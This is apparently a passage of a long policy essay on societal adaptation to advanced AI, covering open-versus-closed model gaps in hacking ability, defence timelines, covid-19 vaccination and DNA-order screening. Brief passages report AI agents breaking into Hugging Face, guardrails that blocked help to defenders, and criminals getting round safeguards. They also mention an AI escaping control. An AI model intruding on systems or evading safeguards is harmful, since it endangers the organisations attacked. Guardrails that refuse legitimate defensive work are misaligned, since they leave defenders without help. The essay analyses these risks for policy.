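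*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by the academic and policy researchers Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, starts from the same fact as Yudkowsky's first premise. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must stop the spread of AI, but the paper concludes that society must also prepare to live with that spread. The computing for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match the model for a tenth as much. As costs fall, governments would have to police ever smaller developers, which would be impractical and unwelcome.

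They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Harm follows a chain from the development of a capability to its spread, its use, a first harmful event and the wider consequences, and adaptation works on the last three. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to attack a power grid. States can avoid the attack by agreeing to prosecute terrorists across borders, grid operators can defend against it with their own AI and shared warnings, and both can remedy the damage with spare capacity, quick repairs and compensation. Adaptation therefore involves many institutions, and if one fails, another may still prevent or limit the harm.

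The same researchers offer road deaths and smoking in Britain as evidence that societies adapt. In both cases the harm rose and then fell, and on the roads speed limits and safety campaigns helped, as did individual caution. These are real successes, but they took decades, and people learned from a great many deaths. Adaptation is a strong answer to criminals with capable AI but a weak one to Yudkowsky's second premise, that a single unaligned system would kill everyone. Remedies need survivors to carry them out, so only avoidance and defence could help against such a system, and they would have to work the first time.

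### Could AI make institutions themselves more capable?

The arguments so far assume that institutions stay the same and AI gives them better tools. Some optimists also expect AI to improve the institutions themselves. Buterin calls AI an ingredient in governance, and he applies this idea in his scheme for funding open-source software. Jurors answer a small random sample of narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to a given result. Competing AI models estimate the answers to the rest, and the scheme divides the money using the mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers. He keeps the questions narrow because people are bad at answering broad ones. In one well-known study, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000.

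It is sensible for AI to do most of the work, which no jury could do, while people keep the final say. Christiano's view that checking a proposal is much easier than producing one supports designs like this. But people must first provide the money and agree to abide by the result, and a model can't do either for them.

Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to make DNA firms screen their orders. Its staff spend 15 of these on analysis, drafting and reading public comments. The other 9 go on a fixed consultation period, a minister's approval and a court challenge. If AI makes the staff's work ten times faster, the total falls to 1.5 + 9 = 10.5 months. That is a little over twice as fast, but even instant staff work would leave the 9 months. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in parallel computing. The firms' lawyers would have AI too, and if they used it to file more objections, the 9 months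 might grow.

A legislature could shorten the consultation period, but that period exists so that people affected by a rule can object, and an official with excellent AI advice still has no right to ignore them. Trust is also a problem. If the AI's analysis favours the company that built it, a ministry has good reason to commission a separate analysis, and using a second model from the same company would not reassure anyone.

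AI can help reconcile conflicting interests when a deal is possible. In the water-plant example, a payment of 7 from the people whom hardening protects would have left everyone better off. AI could find the thousands of beneficiaries, estimate what each one gains and draft the contracts. But each beneficiary would still prefer that the others paid, and only a body with the power to tax can make them all contribute. When one side profits from the danger, as a frontier developer might from staying ahead of its rivals, there may be no deal that both sides would accept.

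AI would therefore help most where officials agree on the goal and have the authority to pursue it, but lack staff. Much of the case for long-term safety depends on agreements between rival states, where AI would help least.

### Would people react in time?

Optimists often add that people who forecast disaster extrapolate the danger but assume everyone will keep behaving as they do today, even when they can see a catastrophe coming. On this view, an observer who found the risks of AI obvious in 2021 was wrong to conclude from governments' inaction that they were incapable of acting. Officials may not yet have seen evidence that convinced them, and would act once they did. A commenter under Christiano's post similarly expected new regulation and rapid growth in alignment research to become possible as AI approached human level.

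This is a good objection to straight-line forecasts, though a reaction can be late or foolish, and Christiano himself expects agreement about the danger to come late. People did react in time to the Year 2000 problem. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 00 as 1900. Some systems failed early. Shops' card terminals rejected cards that expired in 2000, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills. Firms and governments then went through their software, widening dates to four digits or making programs treat low numbers as years in the new century.

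The US Commerce Department estimated that fixing the Y2K bug cost the United States about $100 billion. Businesses paid most of this to fix their own systems, and the federal government paid less than a tenth. The government also helped in ways that required little public spending. Regulators made listed companies tell investors how prepared they were, and a 1998 law gave firms some protection from lawsuits when they shared information about the bug in good faith. The law addressed a clear cause of inadequacy, because the risk of being sued had given companies a reason to keep quiet about faults they knew of.

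Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Skeptics of the repair work point to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which spent far less and suffered few serious failures. Defenders answer that these countries relied less on old custom-built software and benefited when American suppliers corrected products sold worldwide. One fault that slipped through disrupted an American spy-satellite system for several days, and another led a laboratory in Sheffield to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Most likely, the essential repairs were worth making and anxious managers also paid for many that were not. This counts as a success for civilizational adequacy, because overspending on a defence is a much smaller failure than going without it.

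The Y2K repair had advantages that hardening against AI mostly lacks. Everybody knew the deadline, and no lobby could postpone it. Engineers agreed about the fault and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward, whereas no similar test shows that a network would withstand an AI cleverer than its designers. No attacker was looking for the systems that engineers had missed. A company that neglected the work mostly harmed itself and its customers, while a careless AI developer could harm everyone.

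Ordinary software flaws are more like the Year 2000 problem. Once an AI has found one, engineers can agree on what is wrong and test the patch, and coordinated disclosure gives them a deadline. But the finder sets that deadline and may extend it, and attackers who discover the flaw independently can exploit it before then.

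## How fast would hardening have to be?

Whether a defence arrives in time depends on how long defenders take and how long they have. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from the literature. It divides the work into noticing the danger, deciding what to do, building the defence and installing it. If each stage starts when the one before it ends, the defence is in time only if

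notice + decide + build + install < head start.

Suppose a new AI model can find flaws in the control software of water plants. Officials take one month to notice, and two more to agree on and fund a response. Engineers then spend six months writing and testing repairs, and plant operators take four months to install them. The table shows how many months an aligned AI could save.

| | Notice | Decide | Build | Install | Total |
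|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No help from AI | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| AI builds ten times faster | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 7.6 |
| AI builds instantly | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| AI builds ten times faster and halves the other stages | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 4.1 |

Building ten times faster cuts that stage from 6 months to 0.6, so further speedups there can save at most another 0.6 months. Noticing, deciding and installing still take seven months, and they are mostly human work. To get the total well below seven months, AI has to speed up those stages too, and officials and operators have to let it. For example, an AI might install a repair in minutes, but an operator who will only restart the plant during its yearly maintenance would still wait for months.

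Starting earlier can help as much as working faster. If officials foresee the capability five months before any model has it, they finish −5 + 2 + 6 + 4 = 7 months after it appears, the same as if AI had made building instant. But they would have to spend money on a danger that nobody had yet demonstrated.

New dangers may also appear before defenders have dealt with the old ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important changes in AI with the time society needs to respond to each. Suppose a new danger appears every 4 months and each takes 13 months to deal with. If separate teams work in parallel, each defence is ready 13 months after its danger appears. If the same few people must handle the dangers one after another, the second defence is ready 22 months after its danger appears, and the third is ready 31 months after. But according to the paper,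 slow responses do not prove that control is falling further behind. Existing restrictions may already cover a new capability, or a developer may hold a model back until better controls are ready.

### How long is the head start?

The best measurements concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor them and cut them off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have before criminals can use the same abilities freely.

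Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This test is generous, because an open model can count as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months.

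In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated networks, including a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to breach. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, roughly matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has a later estimate for GLM-5.2's successor.

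| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | about 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

All of these gaps are well short of 13 months, and none is longer than the 7 months that the other stages would take if building were instant. If the invented stages were realistic, defenders would need to build the defence with AI and also notice, decide or install faster than in the example.

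The real gap may be longer than the table shows. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks indicate. Epoch's four-month gap would then be nearly eight months, barely enough for the 7.6-month case.

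It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch's general figure rose from 3 months to 4. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

A single figure also leaves out differences in reliability. In AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack on the simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six or seven. Kimi K3 is clearly weaker, but an attacker who can try ten similar networks with a one-in-ten chance at each has a 65 per cent chance of getting into at least one. The attacker's chances against real companies would probably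 be lower, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

These measurements are little help in estimating the head start that matters most to pessimists, which is the time until somebody else can build an unaligned AI capable of killing everyone. A 13-month defence would fit within the two years that Yudkowsky suggests, but not if the developer first spent most of that time aligning its system.

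### What makes the head start shorter or longer?

The measured gaps apply only if attackers wait for somebody to publish an open model, and they may not have to. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI that carries out AI research, warns that attackers could steal critical AI software and build on it without a skilled research team of their own. If thieves copy the leading model in the week its developer finishes it, defenders have a head start of at most a week.

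A rival developer can have much the same effect. The jump in April 2026 came from two closed models by competing companies, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so neither company was ahead of the other for long. If the second company had been careless, defenders would have had weeks to prepare instead of months. Rivals may also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This would let them benefit from the leader's work without stealing the model itself. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American government's science adviser accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic.

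A criminal who gets around the leading model's safeguards has the newest capability on the day of release, so defenders have no head start over that criminal. The gap between open and closed models therefore helps defenders only if the closed models' safeguards mostly work.

Access limits can make the head start longer. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and delayed publishing the weights while it finished its safety work. By mid-October Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model, so the delay lasted about two months at most. That would help in the 7.6-month example but would not be enough for a defence that takes 13 months.

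Limiting access to a model helps defenders only if they can use it while attackers cannot. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* recounts that guardrails kept closed models from helping against the attack, while an open-weight model did help. That model was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If a developer delays a model by three months for everyone, hospitals get no head start over hackers in using it, though they can still prepare in other ways if someone warns them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* therefore counts the time society has to prepare from the day a developer tells governments about a capability, which can be well before release.

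Some people doubt that access limits can provide more than a short delay. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict strong hacking abilities to well-intentioned people.

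### How many people does a defence have to cover?

The model so far has a single date by which every operator has installed a defence. In practice, some operators install it at once and others never do. How much this matters depends on whether an unprotected operator endangers others or only itself.

Suppose 100 operators each have a 5 per cent chance of being unprotected, and a successful attack on one doesn't harm the others. An attack on all of them then harms five on average instead of 100. The defence prevents 95 per cent of the damage, and reducing the chance of being unprotected to 1 per cent would prevent four-fifths of what is left.

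If a single gap lets the attacker harm everyone, the same coverage gives almost no protection. With 100 operators, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Reducing each operator's chance of being unprotected to 1 per cent still leaves a 63 per cent chance of a gap. To bring that down to 5 per cent, each operator's chance of being unprotected would have to be about one in 2,000.

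This changes how long installation takes. Suppose half of the remaining unprotected operators install the defence each month. After four months about 94 per cent have it, which is good progress if each operator bears only its own loss. Cutting the unprotected share to one in 2,000 takes 11 months, so the total in the first row of the timing table rises from 13 months to 20.

Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is mostly a threat of the first kind, because a hospital that protects itself is safer even if other hospitals do nothing. Dangerous DNA is much closer to the second kind, because a terrorist needs only one firm that fills the order without checking it. Yudkowsky treats AI developers the same way, because one careless developer is enough. Publishing model weights is also a threat of the second kind, because one company can make a capability available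 to everyone.

Epidemics fall in between. An unprotected person can infect others, but an outbreak can still die out when many people ignore the advice, as in Buterin's imagined pandemic. Air filters can therefore save many lives at a level of coverage that, for DNA screening, would hardly hinder a determined buyer of dangerous DNA. This is a good reason to fund filters even if almost every DNA firm already screens its orders.

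The 99.4 per cent figure also depends on the operators' failures being independent. If all 100 rely on one security company with a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of a gap is only 5 per cent. With ten such companies serving ten operators each, it is 40 per cent. Sharing a supplier therefore helps when one gap would be fatal. Where each operator bears only its own loss, the average damage is the same either way, but independent failures usually hit a few operators at a time, while a shared supplier creates a small chance that all 100 are hit at once. The same would be true if every hospital relied on the same aligned AI.

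A gap also does no harm until an attacker finds it. If 5 per cent of DNA firms don't screen, a buyer who picks one firm at random succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and one who tries ten succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Firms could make the search much riskier by reporting refused orders to the police and to one another. In software, attackers can often search without anyone noticing, and AI makes searching easier.

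Even a complete defence against one kind of attack may leave others open. *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity* describes how attackers can respond to a defence by "switching" to a different weapon or "escalating", which means modifying the original weapon to get past it. If vaccines protect everyone against anthrax, an attacker can choose smallpox. The post recommends defences that work against many threats at once, and a reader's comment on it lists air filters, protective equipment and shelters as examples. These are slow to build and install, but a government can start before it knows which germ an attacker will choose.

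### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes that society prepare for a dangerous capability in the time between the first clear forecast of it and its wide availability. She calls this head start an "adaptation buffer".

Like Bernardi and colleagues, she argues that restricting access gets harder as the cost of any given ability falls. She compares this with a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium, until inspectors must watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly attributes whatever success nuclear controls have had to a physical bottleneck, the need for enriched uranium. Epoch found in 2025 that models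 small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

Toner would lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and limited delays before developers openly release dangerous capabilities. In the timing model, the forecasts let defenders start earlier, and the delays extend the head start. During the buffer, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, stockpile protective equipment, and plan how to recover from large cyberattacks. Toner offers these measures as sketches and says she is no expert in either field. Many of the measures don't need AI, so a government that distrusts the leading developer's model could still carry them out.

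In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing this. This buffer may be much longer than the four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open models, because it starts with the forecast. But a forecast is useful only to people with the money and authority to act on it.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. She also doesn't like society's chances if several dangers arrive together within a few years. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* makes the more general objection that attackers and defenders stay in balance only while conditions change slowly compared with how fast each side adapts. A sufficiently potent bioweapon might leave people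 no time to adapt, as happened to the dodo when humans arrived.

Attackers also keep adapting after the buffer ends. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of openly releasing dangerous models, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Preparing once would not be enough, so the hospital would need staff or software that could keep changing its defences.

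The timing model shows how the leading AI can fail to defend against weaker ones. Some people argue that it will always succeed, and Toner thinks it will in some cases. But suppose that after the leading developer gets a capability, attackers take 6 months to get it too, and defenders take 13 months to install a defence against it. Attackers' newest capabilities are then always 7 months ahead of the installed defences, even though the leading model is 6 months ahead of anything the attackers have.

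Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI and excludes AI that escapes human control. Societies have long dealt with criminals using new tools, and have usually adapted over time. But societies have no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against them.

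## How did states handle covid-19 and later pandemic threats?

Covid-19 tested whether governments protect people from a danger experts had warned about for years. Nearly everyone agreed that the goal was to prevent deaths, and scientists had designed a good vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. How long people waited for protection depended much more on testing, money and politics than on vaccine design.

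### From the genome to the vaccine

Doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia in December 2019. By 5 January 2020 Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had the genome of the virus that caused it, and on 11 January Zhang let a colleague publish it without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Vaccine designers needed only the genome to start work, so each day that officials kept it secret delayed them by a day.

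| Event | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---:|
| A colleague of Zhang's publishes the genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna, an American company, settles its vaccine's design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Britain authorises the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
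| First patient receives it outside a trial | 8 December 2020 | 332 |
| Full vaccination reaches 69% in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones | 8 December 2021 | 697 |

Russia had registered a vaccine in August 2020, before testing it in a large trial. Even the time from the publication of the virus's genome to the British decision was far shorter than the previous record for a new vaccine, which was about four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

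Yudkowsky's complaint that people can design a vaccine in a day and then wait for bureaucracy fits the first line of this timetable better than the rest, because most of the wait was for testing. Pfizer and BioNTech gave half of their roughly 43,000 volunteers a placebo and waited for people to fall ill. Of the 170 who did, 162 had received the placebo. The pace depended on how fast the virus was spreading around the volunteers, so staff couldn't speed it up by working harder. The American regulator also wanted two months of safety data on at least half of the volunteers.

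Governments could have avoided some of this delay by letting researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to learn sooner whether the vaccines worked, but nobody ran such an experiment before the first authorisations. An aligned AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved Moderna two days. To save months, it would have had to predict trial results so reliably that regulators accepted a smaller trial, and they would have needed good reasons to trust its predictions.

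### How Operation Warp Speed removed a delay

Firms usually build up production only after a trial succeeds, because many vaccines fail. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, paid for production while trials were still running. It backed six vaccines of different kinds and gave most of the companies money for development and manufacturing. Pfizer took no development money, but in July it signed a contract to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if its vaccine won authorisation.

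An example with invented numbers shows why the government had to pay. Suppose a trial takes four months and producing the first large batch takes six. Doing both at once takes six months instead of ten. But if the batch costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 40 per cent chance of passing its trial, a firm that starts production early will waste $600 million on average. It will do so only if being early would earn it at least $1.5 billion extra when the vaccine works. A government that pays for six such vaccines will waste $3.6 billion on average, and if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 per cent. The pandemic was costing the American economy far more than $3.6 billion a month.

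Nobody could have known in May 2020 which two of the six vaccines would never be authorised in the United States, so the programme was not wasteful. Officials saw that firms stood to gain less from the vaccines than society did, and they corrected the firms' incentives by ordering doses.

The US government did less well at getting people vaccinated. It had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than three million had received a dose by then. Local health departments had to organise the injections, and Congress approved most of the money for this only in the last week of December. By April 2021 the country was giving about three million doses a day. The delay therefore lasted only weeks, but it came during a severe winter wave.

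### How many deaths did the vaccines prevent?

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. Their model moves people of different ages between being susceptible, infected and immune. For each country, they varied the transmission rate over time until the modelled deaths matched the recorded deaths. They then reran the model without vaccines and counted the extra deaths.

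Researchers matched the model to officially reported covid-19 deaths and estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. Because many countries record deaths badly, the researchers also matched the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. This raised the estimate to 19.8 million, or 63 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

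Both figures assume that people and governments would have behaved the same way without a vaccine, which is probably wrong. Britain lifted its restrictions in 2021 because most adults had been vaccinated, and without vaccines it would presumably have kept some in place. The vaccines may therefore have prevented fewer deaths than the figures suggest, but they also spared people a long period of restrictions, which the model doesn't count.

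The benefit of vaccination was very uneven. COVAX, an international scheme to supply vaccines to poorer countries, aimed to vaccinate 20 per cent of people in the countries it served by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization (WHO) aimed for 40 per cent in every country. Forty-one countries missed the COVAX target and 96 missed the WHO's. The table uses the estimates based on excess deaths.

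| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated after one year | Deaths prevented | Further deaths prevented if all had reached 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 68.8% | 8.0 million | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 4.2 million | 51,000 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 7.4 million | 348,000 |
| Low | 3.6% | 180,000 | 200,000 |

Reaching 40 per cent vaccination coverage everywhere would have prevented about 599,000 more deaths, and reaching the COVAX target would have prevented about 157,000. The larger figure is only 3 per cent of the lives that vaccines saved worldwide, but reaching 40 per cent would have more than doubled the number saved in low-income countries. The estimate probably understates what better supply could have done, because Watson and colleagues scaled up each country's actual vaccination programme by a constant factor and left late starts unchanged.

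COVAX's shortfall has been blamed on some countries buying a disproportionate share of the supply, manufacturers not delivering what they had promised, doses arriving unpredictably and close to expiry, and many people refusing the vaccine. Two years later, only about a third of people in low-income countries had received even one dose. Rich states did a fairly adequate job of protecting their own voters and a much worse one of protecting everyone. If an aligned AI produces a defence that states must buy, rich states will probably get it first again.

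### Why did Britain decide so late?

Britain has examined its record more thoroughly than most countries, through a public inquiry under a former judge, Heather Hallett. In 2019 people at home and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Hallett called this belief dangerously mistaken in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024). The government had planned for influenza. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials had never properly tested it. When covid-19 arrived, they neither applied nor adapted it. Testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected is one of the first defences against a new disease, but officials had no system for this that they could expand quickly.

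The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the four governments of the United Kingdom repeatedly did too little, too late. Ministers had too few tests to tell how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave them misleading assurances. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month", in which Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency meetings and activity slowed for a school holiday.

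By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concludes that the government should have locked down a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It also thinks that voluntary measures before 16 March might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

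A team at Imperial College London produced the inquiry's estimate that 23,000 lives could have been saved, which amounts to a 48 per cent cut in deaths in the first wave. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two academics who have long criticised lockdowns, dispute the figure and complain that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*).

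They are right that nobody can observe the alternative, and the estimate depends heavily on how fast infections were growing. As a rough calculation, suppose deaths in the wave are proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown begins. A cut of 48 per cent then means that infections almost doubled between 16 and 23 March. If they were doubling every three and a half days, locking down on 16 March would have cut deaths by 75 per cent, or about 36,000. If people were already staying at home and infections were doubling only every two weeks, the cut would have been 29 per cent, or about 14,000. The inquiry's figure also covers only the first wave, and some of the people spared in the spring might have died in the autumn. The estimate of 23,000 is therefore far less certain than it sounds, but if infections were growing at all that week, the delay led to more deaths in the first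 wave.

The four UK governments had less excuse for their mistakes later in 2020. In England, ministers imposed weak restrictions that autumn despite warnings, and a short lockdown in late September or early October might have prevented the longer one in November. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it waited until 23 October to impose them. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. At the end of the year, all four governments responded slowly to the more infectious Alpha variant, although the inquiry considers such a variant entirely foreseeable.

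All four governments did better in 2021. When the Delta variant appeared in March, they postponed reopening so that more people could get vaccinated first. They learned to do this only after a year and two large waves of deaths. Learning this slowly would be tolerable for a danger that returns in similar forms, but useless against one that people have to stop the first time.

Britain was slow to impose restrictions in 2020, but at the end of that year it became the first country to authorise the Pfizer vaccine. This is probably because politicians can get credit for a vaccine at little political risk, while a lockdown that works leaves voters wondering whether it was necessary.

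### Did states prepare for the next pandemic?

In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, but no country can sign it yet. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, it opens for signature only once members have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Under the proposed arrangement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

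Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex and gave themselves another year. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the PABS system should cover and which laboratories and databases should belong to it, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. A few delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that month that the real deadline was the next pandemic. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

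The two sides of the dispute have conflicting interests. A poor country that finds a new virus loses its bargaining power once it publishes the genome. In 2020 companies used Zhang's sequence for free, and a year after the first injection hardly anyone in low-income countries had been fully vaccinated. Those countries therefore have good reason to settle the terms beforehand, and countries with large drug companies have reason to resist. An AI could draft compromises for them, but their disagreement does not come from a lack of drafts.

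The United States will probably not take part in the agreement. It left the WHO on 22 January 2026 and rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). The article, from a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, also reports that other states accepted the amendments, which came into force in Canada in May 2026. American taxpayers financed several of the main covid-19 vaccines, so an agreement without the United States would cover much less of the likely vaccine supply.

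The American government has also cut funding for some of the technology that worked. In May 2025 it cancelled $766 million in awards for Moderna's work on pandemic influenza vaccines, and in August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Moderna's and Pfizer's covid-19 vaccines both used mRNA, which carries instructions for making a piece of the virus and lets designers start as soon as they have the virus's genome. Kennedy said that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. Many vaccinated people did still catch covid-19, but Watson and colleagues attribute 79 per cent of the deaths prevented to direct protection of the people who were vaccinated, so a vaccine can save millions of lives without stopping the virus from spreading. The cancellations were a failure of willingness, because the health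 department had the money and staff but chose to spend less on what had been the fastest defence in 2020.

### Bird flu in cattle

H5N1, a bird flu virus, was detected in American dairy cattle in March 2024. It has since caused more than 1,200 recorded cases in cattle across 22 states, including at least 146 cases in 2026, according to WOWO's *State agriculture officials urge USDA to speed up bird flu vaccine plan*. People who work with infected animals sometimes catch it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 75 human cases of H5 bird flu by 20 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Bird Flu Death Linked to Dairy Cows* (2026). Three people in the United States have died of bird flu since 2024, one of them from a different strain, H5N5. Nobody has found the virus spreading from person to person there.

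Some of the response has been good. In December 2024, nine months after the first detection, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began a national milk testing programme, which can identify infected herds before anyone falls ill. Oregon has tested milk every week since late 2024. In November 2026 the testing found the state's first infected herd, and officials quarantined the farm, according to KLCC's *Oregon agriculture officials confirm state’s first case of bird flu* (2026). Washington State ran more than 7,000 farm tests over two years before finding its first infected herd in October 2026. Health workers there then enrolled dairy workers in daily symptom checks by text message. One of three infected workers died, but officials knew where to look for other infected workers.

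Other states do much less. According to KSL's *Washington reports first US bird flu death of 2026* (2026), Utah's agriculture department agreed to tell health officials about outbreaks on farms as long as they did not track the workers' health. Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, said in the same report that the picture of H5N1 was "the murkiest it's ever been". She worries that bird flu and seasonal flu could swap genes in a person or animal infected with both. Millstein's *Bird Flu Spreads Amid Worrying Cuts to Federal Agency Oversight* (2026) reports that the USDA has loosened its testing rules for dairy cattle and that the CDC has lost nearly a third of its staff. A farmworkers' union adds that immigration raids make some workers reluctant to talk to health agencies, so there may be more human cases than the CDC has counted.

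Vaccinating cattle against bird flu has been slower still. On 6 November 2026, two national associations of state agriculture and animal-health officials asked the USDA for an emergency plan for voluntary vaccination. By then, more than two and a half years after the virus was first detected in cattle, several vaccines were still in field trials or awaiting approval, while the human covid-19 vaccine took less than eleven months. The federal government had promised $1 billion in 2025 to fight bird flu in poultry, after outbreaks pushed up egg prices, and state officials now want a similar commitment for cattle.

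Officials have a reasonable case for some restraint. Most human infections have been mild, and the CDC rates the risk to the public as low. Emergency programmes for every animal virus that infects a few dozen people would be expensive, and most would prove unnecessary. But testing milk and checking on workers are cheap, and they are how officials find out whether the risk is still low.

### Screening orders for DNA

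Rules on screening DNA orders are a better guide than the covid-19 response to how governments treat a danger that has not yet killed anyone. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from firms that check their orders and customers. In May 2025, just after the requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. That deadline passed without a replacement.

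Even the original framework had a large gap, because it bound only buyers who received federal money. A terrorist could pay privately and pick a careless firm. Britain issued guidance in October 2024, but firms may ignore it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, which the European Parliament and the member states then had to consider. Most of the large DNA firms already screen voluntarily, and their trade group says its members make up about 80 per cent of the market. Reaching that share without a law is a real achievement, but it is well short of the near-complete coverage that screening needs.

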